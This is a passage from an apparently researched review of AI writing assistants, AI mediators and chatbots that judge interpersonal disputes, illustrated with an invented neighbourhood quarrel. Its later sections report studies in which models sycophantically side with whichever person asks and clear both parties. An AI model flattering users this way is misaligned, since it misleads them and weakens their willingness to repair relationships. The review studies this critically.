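The partner probably gained more than the user because the rewordings were for the partner's benefit. Ruth's assistant helps Colin feel heard, but Colin has no assistant and doesn't have to reply as kindly. In the receptiveness training described earlier, the people who answered trained writers picked up only a little of their tone. Giving both partners an assistant would show whether the one-sided help explains the difference. The early version of the paper also raises the possibility that the benefits reach only people who don't know a model is involved. The users knew because they had taken a tutorial on it.

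### Who did the listening

Argyle's team wanted to make people feel understood and measured that feeling, so their results don't show that anyone understood the other person better. A fair restatement is normally a sign of listening, because on her own Ruth couldn't restate Colin's worry about his customers without having taken it in. With an assistant, she can send the same sentence by clicking on it. The sentence then shows only that GPT-3 processed Colin's comment, and perhaps that Ruth glanced at the result. The validating version shows even less, because it could be sent to any shopkeeper in any dispute.

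The assistant could even make a misreading harder to correct. Ruth's draft accuses Colin of valuing parking above a child's life. This is unfair, but it shows him what she thinks he believes, and he could answer, "I never said that." All three rewordings delete the accusation. Colin now feels better understood, but Ruth still thinks he values parking above a child's safety, and he has no reason to correct her.

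On the other hand, Ruth has to read the suggestions to choose one, and the restating version might draw her attention to the customers who can't walk far. The users in the experiment did change, ending up about as willing as their partners to respect opponents, but that may be because they had just seen themselves being polite. The researchers could have tested whether the assistant helped users understand their partners by having the partners mark the users' own restatements, with and without an assistant.

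### Later experiments on wording

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. The closest study is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), in which 711 Americans discussed divisive topics in small chat rooms. They talked for four rounds of three minutes and could change rooms after each one. In some sessions they had no help, and in others OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages during the conversation, following either assertive or conciliatory instructions. With the assertive instructions, it pushed the user's own view firmly, even if that was divisive. With the conciliatory instructions, it also took account of what the others in the room thought, acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

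With conciliatory suggestions, people ended up in rooms with a wider mix of opinions. The researchers measured this by the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a room, which is close to 1 when people talk only to those who agree with them and 0 when they mix at random. The correlation fell by 0.135 over the session with conciliatory suggestions, but stayed level or rose slightly without help. Assertive suggestions had no significant effect on the correlation, but the average opinions of different rooms moved further apart than they did without help.

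Huq and colleagues also tested whether advice alone was enough. Another group saw an on-screen message telling them to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. The message had no detectable effect on who talked to whom, which fits the earlier finding that people who are merely told to sound receptive use the wrong cues. However, the researchers ran this group in May 2026, nine or ten months after the others, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one.

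A quarter of the people offered conciliatory suggestions never used any. Those who did use suggestions, of either kind, sent 96% of them unchanged. They may have picked only the ones that said exactly what they meant, but in a three-minute round they more likely didn't think about it much. People offered conciliatory suggestions also wrote more positively in the messages they composed themselves, so they seem to have picked up some of the tone. Staying in a room with opponents is a gain, given how much people avoid such conversations, but the study didn't test whether participants understood each other any better.

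Features of a message other than politeness also affect how an opponent replies. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked over 3,300 people in the United States and Britain to write a post about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from an invented user who disagreed, and the researchers randomly varied four features of it. The participants answered, and human coders judged the answers. An answer counted as high quality if it gave a well-reasoned justification or showed willingness to compromise, without any disrespect or partisan attack.

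| Feature of the opponent's message | Increase in the chance of a high-quality answer |
|---|---|
| Respectful, not sarcastic | 9 percentage points |
| Evidence, not just emotion | 6 points |
| Open to compromise | 5 points |
| No mention of a party | 4 to 5 points |

Combining these effects, the researchers estimated that 47% of people would give a high-quality answer to a message with all four good features, compared with 24% for a message with none. University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) therefore reported that the likelihood doubles. Among the 299 people who received one of those two kinds of message, the figures were 47% and 29%, an increase of about 1.6 times. The sample is too small to rule out either estimate, and both are large for a change of style.

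A respectful tone and evidence also made people more willing to accept that there are valid reasons for holding other views. Sarcasm made the opponent seem less well informed, whether or not the message contained evidence. But evidence and openness to compromise helped about as much in sarcastic messages as in respectful ones. As in the gun-policy chats, nothing changed people's positions.

An assistant that leaves the content alone can make Ruth's message more respectful, but it can't add evidence. Ruth already has some evidence from her own life, because a van hit her daughter. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues don't show how well a personal story like that would work, because their emotional messages expressed anger or sadness without giving any reason for it. They also studied only a single reply to a fictional stranger, whereas a real opponent would have answered back.

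### Friendlier but more extreme

For accurate understanding, the most troubling evidence comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced another version of each, working from the writer's paragraph, their notes or just a number showing how far they agreed. The writers then edited that version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved.

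The AI versions made writers seem friendlier (by 4.5 points out of 100) and less angry (3.7 points) than their own paragraphs did, but also more politically extreme (4.5 points) and more confident (7.8 points). If the same thing happened on Station Road, Colin would like Ruth better but have a less accurate idea of what she wants. Researchers who measured only warmth would count this as a success.

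A more favourable interpretation is that the AI version may sometimes convey a writer's views more accurately than their own paragraph does. The study compared the impressions that the two versions gave of the same writer, and a hesitant writer may hold firmer views than their prose conveys. Writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Still, most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme than they were.

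The distortion was also smaller when the model had a full draft to work from, as GPT-3 did in the gun-policy chats. Averaged over 20 qualities, it was 4.8 points when the model rewrote a draft and 10.5 when it had only the number. The researchers also hadn't asked these models to acknowledge an opponent or hedge. Such wording might well cause a different mistake by making Ruth seem less extreme than she is.

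Giving writers the final decision didn't prevent AI from exaggerating their politics. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and warning them about the exaggeration didn't make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect either. Röttger and colleagues had more success when they generated several versions and used a trained model to pick the one that readers would find closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also made writers seem less clear and confident, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that wants people to use its assistant therefore has little reason to use this method. These findings don't address whether suggestions also change what the writer believes.

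### When the recipient suspects a machine

Colin probably won't wonder yet whether Ruth wrote her own messages, though he may one day. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email in an imagined situation and asked what they thought of the sender. People who knew that AI had written the email thought much worse of the sender than people who knew a person had written it. People who had no information about who or what wrote it judged the sender as favourably as those who knew it was a person, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

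Zhu and Molnar compare this with what a consistent reader would do:

*impression when unsure = (chance a person wrote it × impression if a person did) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if AI did)*

Suppose Colin would give Ruth 6 out of 7 for a kind message she wrote herself and 4 for one that AI wrote. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he should give her 5. The participants behaved as though AI almost certainly hadn't written the email, and they were still too generous when the researchers reminded them that it might have.

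If people become suspicious, they will often suspect the wrong messages. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said they had used AI, although humans had written every profile. In six later experiments, more than 4,600 people couldn't reliably tell AI-written profiles from human ones. Live conversation hardly helps. In the text chats that *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes, people identified 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AI. A neighbour who wrote a kind reply without AI could easily be blamed for using it.

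Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, studied why labelling a message as AI-assisted harms the sender's reputation. They asked 280 people to imagine organizing a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Half saw a note under it that read "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

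| John's message | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label hurt people's impression of John when he was being kind, but not when he was being unpleasant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence about the sender, whether it reflects well or badly on them. In a smaller study, people thought an unlabelled apology was much more likely to come from a warm person than a cold one. With the label, they thought the two about equally likely. The evidence is clear that a label undermines kind messages. It is less certain that a label also softens harsh ones, because the small increases for boasting and blame could be due to chance.

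Most people didn't think badly of John for using AI. When the researchers asked why he had done it, the most common explanation was that he needed help finding the words, and very few people blamed bad character. Accounts from real relationships are more divided. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describes a forum thread about a woman who learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card and apology over several months. The most popular reply objected mainly to his lying about it. In the interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most people saw a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort, and one nearly cried with happiness when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the interviewees used AI for such things themselves, so they may be unusually forgiving. Ruth and Colin are also strangers in a quarrel, so he has no affection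 for her that would lead him to give her the benefit of the doubt.

Labeling a text as AI-written doesn't always lower people's opinion of the text itself. In an experiment on relationship advice in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred the AI-written advice even when the researchers labeled it as human and the human advice as AI. Yet *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* notes that most people feel significantly less heard once they learn that a sympathetic message came from AI. These findings are compatible because the usefulness of advice doesn't depend on who wrote it, while people value sympathy partly because somebody took the trouble to offer it.

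A restatement describes the other person's view and can also suggest that the sender listened. Colin can check whether "You expect to lose customers who drive, and some of them can't walk far" is correct without knowing who wrote it. If he also takes it as a sign that Ruth listened, he needs to know whether she did. An assistant could instead tell Ruth that she hasn't answered his point about those customers and let her write the sentence herself. Her sentence would probably be clumsier than the model's, but she would have had to think about his customers to write it.

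## A mediator that joins the argument

A *mediator* addresses both people in an argument and takes neither side, whereas a rewriting assistant helps one person out of the other's sight. Suppose a model joined the Station Road thread and wrote, "Ruth wants a kerb because a van hit her daughter. Colin is worried about customers who can't walk far." Both would know that this was the model's work and not the other person's, and they could correct any mistakes where both would see.

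*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early prototype that used GPT-4 to suggest calmer wording to the disputants, draft messages for a human mediator and, potentially, step into the conversation by itself. Two later studies examined models that step in by themselves, but neither tried them on people having a real quarrel. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people argued live with a mediator present, but the quarrel was invented and another model played the opponent. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) used real quarrels from Reddit, but the people in them never saw the mediator's messages.

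### An argument over a basketball jersey

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) published thousands of disputes role-played by people from over 75 countries, all about the same online purchase. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing and has refused a refund. Each has posted a negative review of the other. The players' instructions contradict each other about what the listing promised, so each can argue in good faith and still look like a liar to the other.

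Hale and Gratch had 164 Americans play the seller in this dispute with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were 50 untrained people from the same recruitment site. GPT-4o played every buyer. In the earlier role-plays, talks usually broke down when the seller answered an angry buyer angrily, but many human buyers never got angry. The researchers used a model to make sure there was a conflict to mediate. They told the sellers only afterwards that the buyer was a model.

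The AI mediator used two models. After every message, GPT-5 mini rated how much the conversation needed an intervention, from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. Otherwise the conversation continued without waiting for the slower model. The human mediators had nearly the same instructions as the AI, which were to let the two sides settle things themselves if possible, and to step in if they became hostile, got stuck, misunderstood each other, made impossible demands or asked for help. Both the human and AI mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which a mediator normally has to find out.

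After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal but got no bonus if anyone walked away.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Disputes that ended in a walk-away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Share of opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | 7% | none |

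The differences in walk-aways could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The 95% margin of error on the gap between AI and human mediators is about 19 percentage points, so the AI might have led to as many as 30 fewer walk-aways per 100 disputes than human mediators did, or as many as 8 more. The artificial buyer also seems to have been much harder to deal with than a person. About one in five disputes ended without a deal when people played both sides, compared with more than half when GPT-4o played the buyer and nobody mediated.

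The AI mediator had a clearer effect on the sellers' language. GPT-4.1 scored the emotion in each message by dividing one point among several emotions and a neutral category. For example, "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" scored 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral. Anger, fear and sadness together averaged 0.24 in the sellers' messages just before the AI mediator stepped in and 0.18 just after. This combined score did not fall significantly when human mediators stepped in.

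To check whether people would have calmed down after an outburst anyway, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have called for an intervention. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly after those points, so the AI's messages probably made a difference.

It is less clear what they affected, because a model scored the messages. When people scored 50 of the same messages, the model's scores for anger correlated fairly well with theirs (0.58), but its scores for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03) hardly correlated at all. So two of the three parts of "negative emotion" may reflect little of what a reader would see in the messages. For anger alone, the difference between the three groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Sellers may also have typed more politely without feeling calmer. Brady's team found that readers of tweets judge outrage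 poorly from the text, and a model also has only the text.

### How much there was to trade

A mediator can sometimes find a deal that gives both sides what they care about most. To measure the opportunity for this, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the four issues according to importance, and gave the artificial buyer the average preferences of earlier human buyers. They then calculated the *integrative potential* of each dispute:

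*integrative potential = 1 − (sum of buyer's points × seller's points on each issue) ÷ (length of buyer's list × length of seller's list)*

The "length" of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared points. The result is 0 if both sides divide their points identically, and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. For the buyer and the average seller, the sum works out like this:

| Issue | Buyer's points | Average seller's points | Product |
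|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 2,217.3 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 424.2 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 251.2 |
| Apology | 13 | 15.1 | 196.3 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 3,089.0 |

The lengths are 62.2 and 53.9, which multiply to about 3,353. Dividing 3,089 by 3,353 gives 0.92, so the integrative potential is about 0.08. Both sides mostly wanted to win the refund.

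A trade could still raise the pair's combined score. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer takes down the bad review, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 30.3, for a total of 87.3. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, they total only 52.9 on those two issues. Individual sellers also varied a lot. One who gave 70 points to the buyer's review and 10 to everything else would have an integrative potential of 0.59 with this buyer, and the same trade would give the pair a total of 127.

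In disputes with more to trade, sellers scored more points with an AI mediator than with a human one (p = 0.04). The evidence that the two sides together did better is borderline (p = 0.056). Walking away counted as zero points, so higher scores could reflect better deals, more deals, or both. The human mediators were all novices, and the comparison doesn't show that the AI mediator was better than having no mediator.

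The AI's advantage may have come from its suggestions. It often offered two complete deals, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both reviews updated either way. The human mediators, who were strangers paid a few dollars, could see the same preferences but tended to say only that both sides would have to compromise. GPT-5 was evidently better at devising deals, but the experiment didn't measure whether the seller understood the buyer any better by the end.

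### Real quarrels with simulated replies

Li and colleagues began with 1,834 Reddit posts about games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sport and technology. Google's Gemini 2.5 picked out the posts most likely to have a "flame war" in the comments and identified the two people who fought most in each. After filtering, 737 arguments remained. The researchers gave these to twelve models and divided mediation into two tasks. In *judgment*, the model identifies unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the argument escalated. In *steering*, it writes a message to calm people down and direct them back to what they disagree about.

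A good judgment of the Station Road thread would include Ruth's mistake in her first reply, where she attributes to Colin a claim he never made. The steering message would then have to correct the mistake without humiliating her. Separating the two tasks is useful because a model could be good at one and bad at the other, though in this study the models that scored well on one usually scored well on both.

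The scoring relied heavily on models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each proposed five to ten standards for mediating each thread, GPT-4.1 merged their lists, and three people checked and edited the result. Another model then gave each mediation a mark from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 7.81, for the smallest Llama model, to 8.41, for two Claude models. The researchers conclude that closed models clearly beat open ones, but GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, both averaged 8.21. The marking model probably gave almost any polite, sensible message about 8, though it is possible that Qwen3-4B mediates about as well as GPT-5.

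To estimate the messages' effect, Li and colleagues inserted messages from six open models into the threads and had a model write what the quarrelling users would say next. The toxicity score, based on how often negative words appeared, ranged from about 25 to 40 depending on the mediating model. Argumentativeness, which weighs signs of disagreement against signs of politeness, stayed between 5.99 and 6.42. The researchers conclude that mediation reduced toxicity but had little effect on argumentativeness. However, the published results include no scores for the threads without mediation, so readers can't check how large either change was.

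A small change in argumentativeness wouldn't be a bad result. If Ruth and Colin stopped insulting each other and went on arguing about the width of the street, the mediator would have succeeded. But we can't tell from a simulation whether the real Colin would do this. He might ignore the message or tell the bot to stay out of the argument.

The paper also names two different models as the simulated user, Qwen3-4B in one place and LLaMA-3-8B in another. Qwen3-4B was also one of the mediators, and the replies to its messages had the lowest toxicity of all. If it also wrote those replies, it was responding to itself. Models did the writing, judging and replying in this study.

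Li and colleagues also compared the style of the models' messages with that of messages written by human mediators, taken from an earlier collection that included Reddit threads. The models' messages were much longer, considerably harder to read, and contained fewer questions. The human mediators used "you" more often, while the models' wording tended to be neutral or collective. The models' messages contained fewer toxic words, but a long, formal paragraph may not hold the attention of somebody like Colin, who gave up on Ruth after one reply.

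### Comparisons with novice and trained mediators

Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Robots in the Middle*, that models compare well with untrained people. Evaluators compared how models and human annotators intervened in 50 written disputes, without knowing which was which. They judged the models' messages at least as good as the humans' in 84% of cases, but the models' choice of intervention type at least as good in only 62%. Wording an intervention well is probably easier for a model than deciding which type a dispute needs.

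*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, also looked at the timing of interventions. GPT-4 read 1,782 of the jersey disputes between people, one exchange at a time, and rated how much each needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.51 out of 10 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.16 in those that ended with one, so they were a fairly good sign of when a dispute was going wrong. The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a novice in the same dispute, without saying which was which, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. But these people were onlookers, who may prefer a thoughtful paragraph that would irritate someone in the middle of a fight.

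Novice mediators may also be easy to beat. In a second study, Hale and colleagues ran 98 live disputes in which novices mediated between a buyer and a seller. The two sides reached a deal 81% of the time when the mediator said something and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators also rated their own performance more highly than the buyers and sellers rated it.

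The researchers then calculated when GPT-4o would have stepped into each of these disputes. In the half where the novice's timing was most like the model's, 11% of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 29% in the other half. They take this as a sign that models would mediate well. But calm disputes could produce a similar pattern, because neither the novice nor the model would step in, so their timing would match, and the dispute would probably end in a deal anyway. The researchers also found that deals were more common when the novice stepped in for the same kind of reason as the model would have. Calm disputes don't explain this finding in the same way, because the comparison left out disputes where the novice stayed silent.

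People's ratings of a mediator may not depend much on how capable it is. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), published three years before ChatGPT, participants rated an automated mediator and a human one as equally fair, effective and efficient. Only their trustworthiness ratings differed. Most participants thought their mediator was human, even when it was automated.

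Comparisons with trained mediators are much rarer. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) includes one, but only for the preparation that mediators do with one party before a joint meeting. In the study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two roommates about chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The system's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error than the professionals' estimates.

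The students did not feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates with either kind of mediator. This feeling of preparedness is the closest thing to accurate understanding that any of these comparisons measured. The system's script included a stage for considering the roommates' views, but the roommates were fictional, and a few minutes of imagining them may not be enough. With so few students, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

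The system told students they were right, or something similar, in 37% of its messages, about twice as often as the professionals did. On a five-point scale, students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important after talking to the system, and 0.36 points less important after talking to a professional. In a second study, less affirming instructions reduced the rate to 17%, but students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The students never went on to negotiate, so nobody knows which kind of preparation would have helped more.

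Professional mediators also do things that these tests would miss. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 of them for *MedAIting with the Mediators* and found that much of their work is invisible or improvised, and that they have to lead people over whom they have no authority. In practice, they often depart from their formal training. A model that follows a training manual closely might therefore do well on a checklist but mediate differently from an experienced person.

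### Two people in a real quarrel

No published trial seems to have had a model mediate a real quarrel in which both people could read its messages. Hale and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a definitive test of how well models mediate would require putting a model directly between two human disputants. Hale and Gratch did not do this, since only one of their disputants was human.

The closest thing to a mediator that joins the argument is probably the chat application that *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested with couples. Like the assistants in the previous section, it holds back aggressive messages and suggests other wording. A user can also press a button for an explanation of what their partner may be feeling and what need may lie behind a complaint. The model bases the explanation on the last 20 messages and quotes from them.

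Each partner sees only the help meant for them. Chan and colleagues chose this design because earlier research suggests that couples may treat a visible chatbot as a referee and compete for its verdict, which would make the fight worse. The same could easily happen on Station Road. If a model wrote that Colin had a point about access, he might well keep quoting it against Ruth.

The couples first used the application to discuss moderately serious disagreements at set times. A friendly, encouraging version did best, changing both how people behaved and how well they thought they understood themselves and their partners. Seven couples then used it for four weeks in conflicts that arose in their daily lives. In these conflicts, a plainer, neutral version had advantages because it took less effort for people who were already upset. This result comes from interviews, because there were too few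 real conflicts for reliable statistics. Couples could also keep their most sensitive fights off the application. Even so, the result suggests that testing mediators in role-plays may be misleading, because people have more patience for reading in role-plays than in real conflicts.

Other studies of couples have come close. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to different versions of an exercise. One version used a chatbot to help partners confide in each other, but the couples weren't quarrelling. In a trial described in Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?*, 258 people brought real conflicts with their partners. About half discussed the conflict with a chatbot and the rest did a writing exercise, but their partners took no part.

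Some couples already use ChatGPT to mediate arguments, without waiting for a trial. Volpe, in *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist*, reports that Nick Sadler and his wife argued over whether she could schedule a short social visit on a free Saturday. He opened a group chat with ChatGPT and told it to act as a neutral mediator. He says it behaved like a trusted friend and suggested that they both consider different perspectives. But Sadler chose the mediator and wrote its instructions, and his wife might reasonably have objected to that if ChatGPT had sided with him.

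A model may also have its own assumptions. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a journalist's account of using ChatGPT as a couple's counsellor, the AI researcher Myra Cheng warns that models learn cultural stereotypes from the internet, including the idea that women do most of the emotional work in a relationship. A mediator with that assumption could repeatedly and politely ask the wife to be more understanding, in messages that would each look fair on their own.

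### When proposing a settlement helps

A *facilitative* mediator helps people communicate and leaves them to find their own solution, while an *evaluative* mediator suggests solutions. Hale and Gratch think models may be naturally evaluative. Their setup encouraged suggesting solutions, since it asked mediators to help find deals that benefited both sides and showed them each side's preferences. But the human mediators had the same task and information, and they rarely suggested trades.

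| Style | What a mediator might write on Station Road |
|---|---|
| Facilitative | "Ruth, what do you think Colin is most worried about? Colin, has she got it right?" |
| Evaluative | "Would you both accept a kerb along the whole road if the council kept two disabled bays outside the shops?" |

Suggesting a settlement makes sense for the jersey. The buyer and seller will never meet again, and once the money and the jersey have changed hands, it hardly matters whether each still thinks the other is a liar. Many small disputes are like this. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes a company, Dyspute.ai, that offers AI mediation for problems like withheld deposits and missing refunds, where a human mediator would often cost more than the sum in dispute. People with a claim that small probably want their money more than they want to understand the other side.

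Proposals can also help people understand each other. If Colin accepts two disabled bays and gives up the other twelve spaces, Ruth learns that he meant what he said about customers who can't walk far. His answer is better evidence than another comment would be, because he has to give something up to agree. The mediator doesn't need to be right, since a rejection can be just as informative if Colin explains it.

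A proposal is less useful when the mediator has misunderstood what someone wants. Negotiators distinguish between a *position*, which is what a person demands, and an *interest*, which is the reason they demand it. Colin's position is that the parking should stay. A model given only this information might offer him twenty new spaces behind the library, five minutes' walk away. The offer would look generous but be useless to the customers he is worried about, and when he turned it down, Ruth would have another reason to think he was unreasonable.

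For example, in one message that Hale and Gratch publish, the AI mediator restates what the two sides want ("I'm hearing Buyer wants a full or partial refund") and, in the same sentence, asks whether they would accept one of two packages. It leaves out why they want it. Because the offer follows immediately, the two people are also more likely to respond to it than to correct the restatement. A more careful mediator would post the restatement first, wait for both people to accept or correct it, and only then suggest anything.

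Sometimes people are quarreling over something a mediator can't trade. In one example from Hale and Gratch, a human mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the jersey, and both sides agreed. Then the seller demanded an apology, the buyer refused to give one unless the seller admitted a mistake, and the talks collapsed. On average, buyers and sellers said they cared least about an apology. The points evidently don't capture how much people care about who was at fault, and a better package of trades would not have settled that question.

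People can also accept a settlement without being satisfied by it. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran over 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 Chinese civil disputes. They separately measured whether the parties accepted the solution, how satisfied they were, and how far they had come to agree on the main issues. One pattern they report is "surface-level consensus". Every party was a model, so the results don't show how common this is among people, but measuring the three outcomes separately is a good idea.

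Wolters Kluwer's mediation blog post *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* argues that people won't take an AI's settlement figure seriously if it seems to come from nowhere, even if it is the best they will get. But after a long day of bargaining, they know the last offer is about as good as any they will see. If that is right, some of the slow, irritating part of mediation makes people willing to accept the result.

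A settlement between Ruth and Colin would have limited value in any case, because the council will decide what happens to the road. They could agree on a kerb and two disabled bays and still get neither. They will also still be living in the same town, where it will matter whether Ruth thinks Colin would put parking ahead of her daughter.

Researchers could easily test whether a mediator improves understanding. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI agents in group negotiations, includes a five-point scale for how well a mediator notices and clears up mistaken perceptions between the parties. The scale rates the mediator's efforts, so a mediator could score well even if the parties still misunderstood each other afterwards. In the jersey dispute, the researchers write the buyer's instructions, so they know what the buyer believes about the listing. After the argument, they would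 only need to ask each seller to describe the buyer's view, and compare the answers from sellers with and without a mediator.

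## When each person asks their own chatbot who is right

Colin doesn't need Ruth's agreement to consult a language model. He can paste the thread into a chatbot and ask whether he was out of order, while Ruth does the same across town. Each chatbot then has a single user to please, and models are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users that they are right. They also have only what that user chooses to give them, which a young adult in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) called "a small snapshot of what's going on". The answers might look like this:

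| Who asks | What the chatbot answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colin | "You made a fair point about customers who can't walk far, and she accused you of not caring about a child's life. No wonder you snapped." | Ruth asked for a kerb, not a ban on cars |
| Ruth | "A van hit your daughter, and he told you that people like you want every car off the road. You were right to stand up for her." | Colin never said that parking matters more than a child's safety |

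Both answers sound reasonable and are factually accurate, but each mentions only the other person's misreading and omits the user's own. Colin already knew that Ruth had misjudged him and needed to hear that he had misjudged her.

### How often models side with the user

The main study of this problem is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported two experiments on people in a preprint (2025) and added a third in the version published in *Science* (2026). Before the experiments, they measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

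The researchers also tested general requests for advice, where human answers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time and models did so 48 percentage points more often. When the person described doing something harmful or dishonest, models endorsed it 47% of the time. These rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which made up most of the answers to the advice questions. The study's best-known figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans do, seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), and doesn't mean 1.49 times as often.

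The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, so every mistake a model made counted as flattery, and a model that guessed at random would have scored 50%. An earlier result in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. In that study, eight models said such writers were not at fault 42% of the time.

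A better test is to give a model the same conflict twice, once from each side. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, while the mother's version describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers". If the model's answer to each version is that the narrator did nothing wrong, it is agreeing with whoever asks. Deciding each version by coin flip would clear both narrators 25% of the time.

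| Model | Cleared both, in the consumer app | Cleared both, through the developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Ruth and Colin would use the apps, where three of the four models were about twice as likely to clear both sides as they were through the developers' interface. Most research on sycophancy uses that interface, so it may underestimate how sycophantic the models are with ordinary users. The apps add their own hidden prompts, which may include an instruction to be warm, but Klem and Peters couldn't determine whether these prompts caused the difference.

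The models had to answer with a one-word verdict, so a model that judged neither person at fault had to clear both. The app figures also date from May 2026, just after OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the study's measures of tone, which GPT-4o scored. GPT-4o scored 53% of a sample of answers as accepting the user's framing of the conflict, while two human markers put the figure at 31% and 36%.

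### What a flattering verdict does to people

In their first two experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 people to imagine being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. The forum's readers had blamed the writer in each case, but the participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done, and then wrote a message to the other person. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either approving or disapproving.

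Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much the approving replies changed these ratings, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or machine-like style | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
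| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

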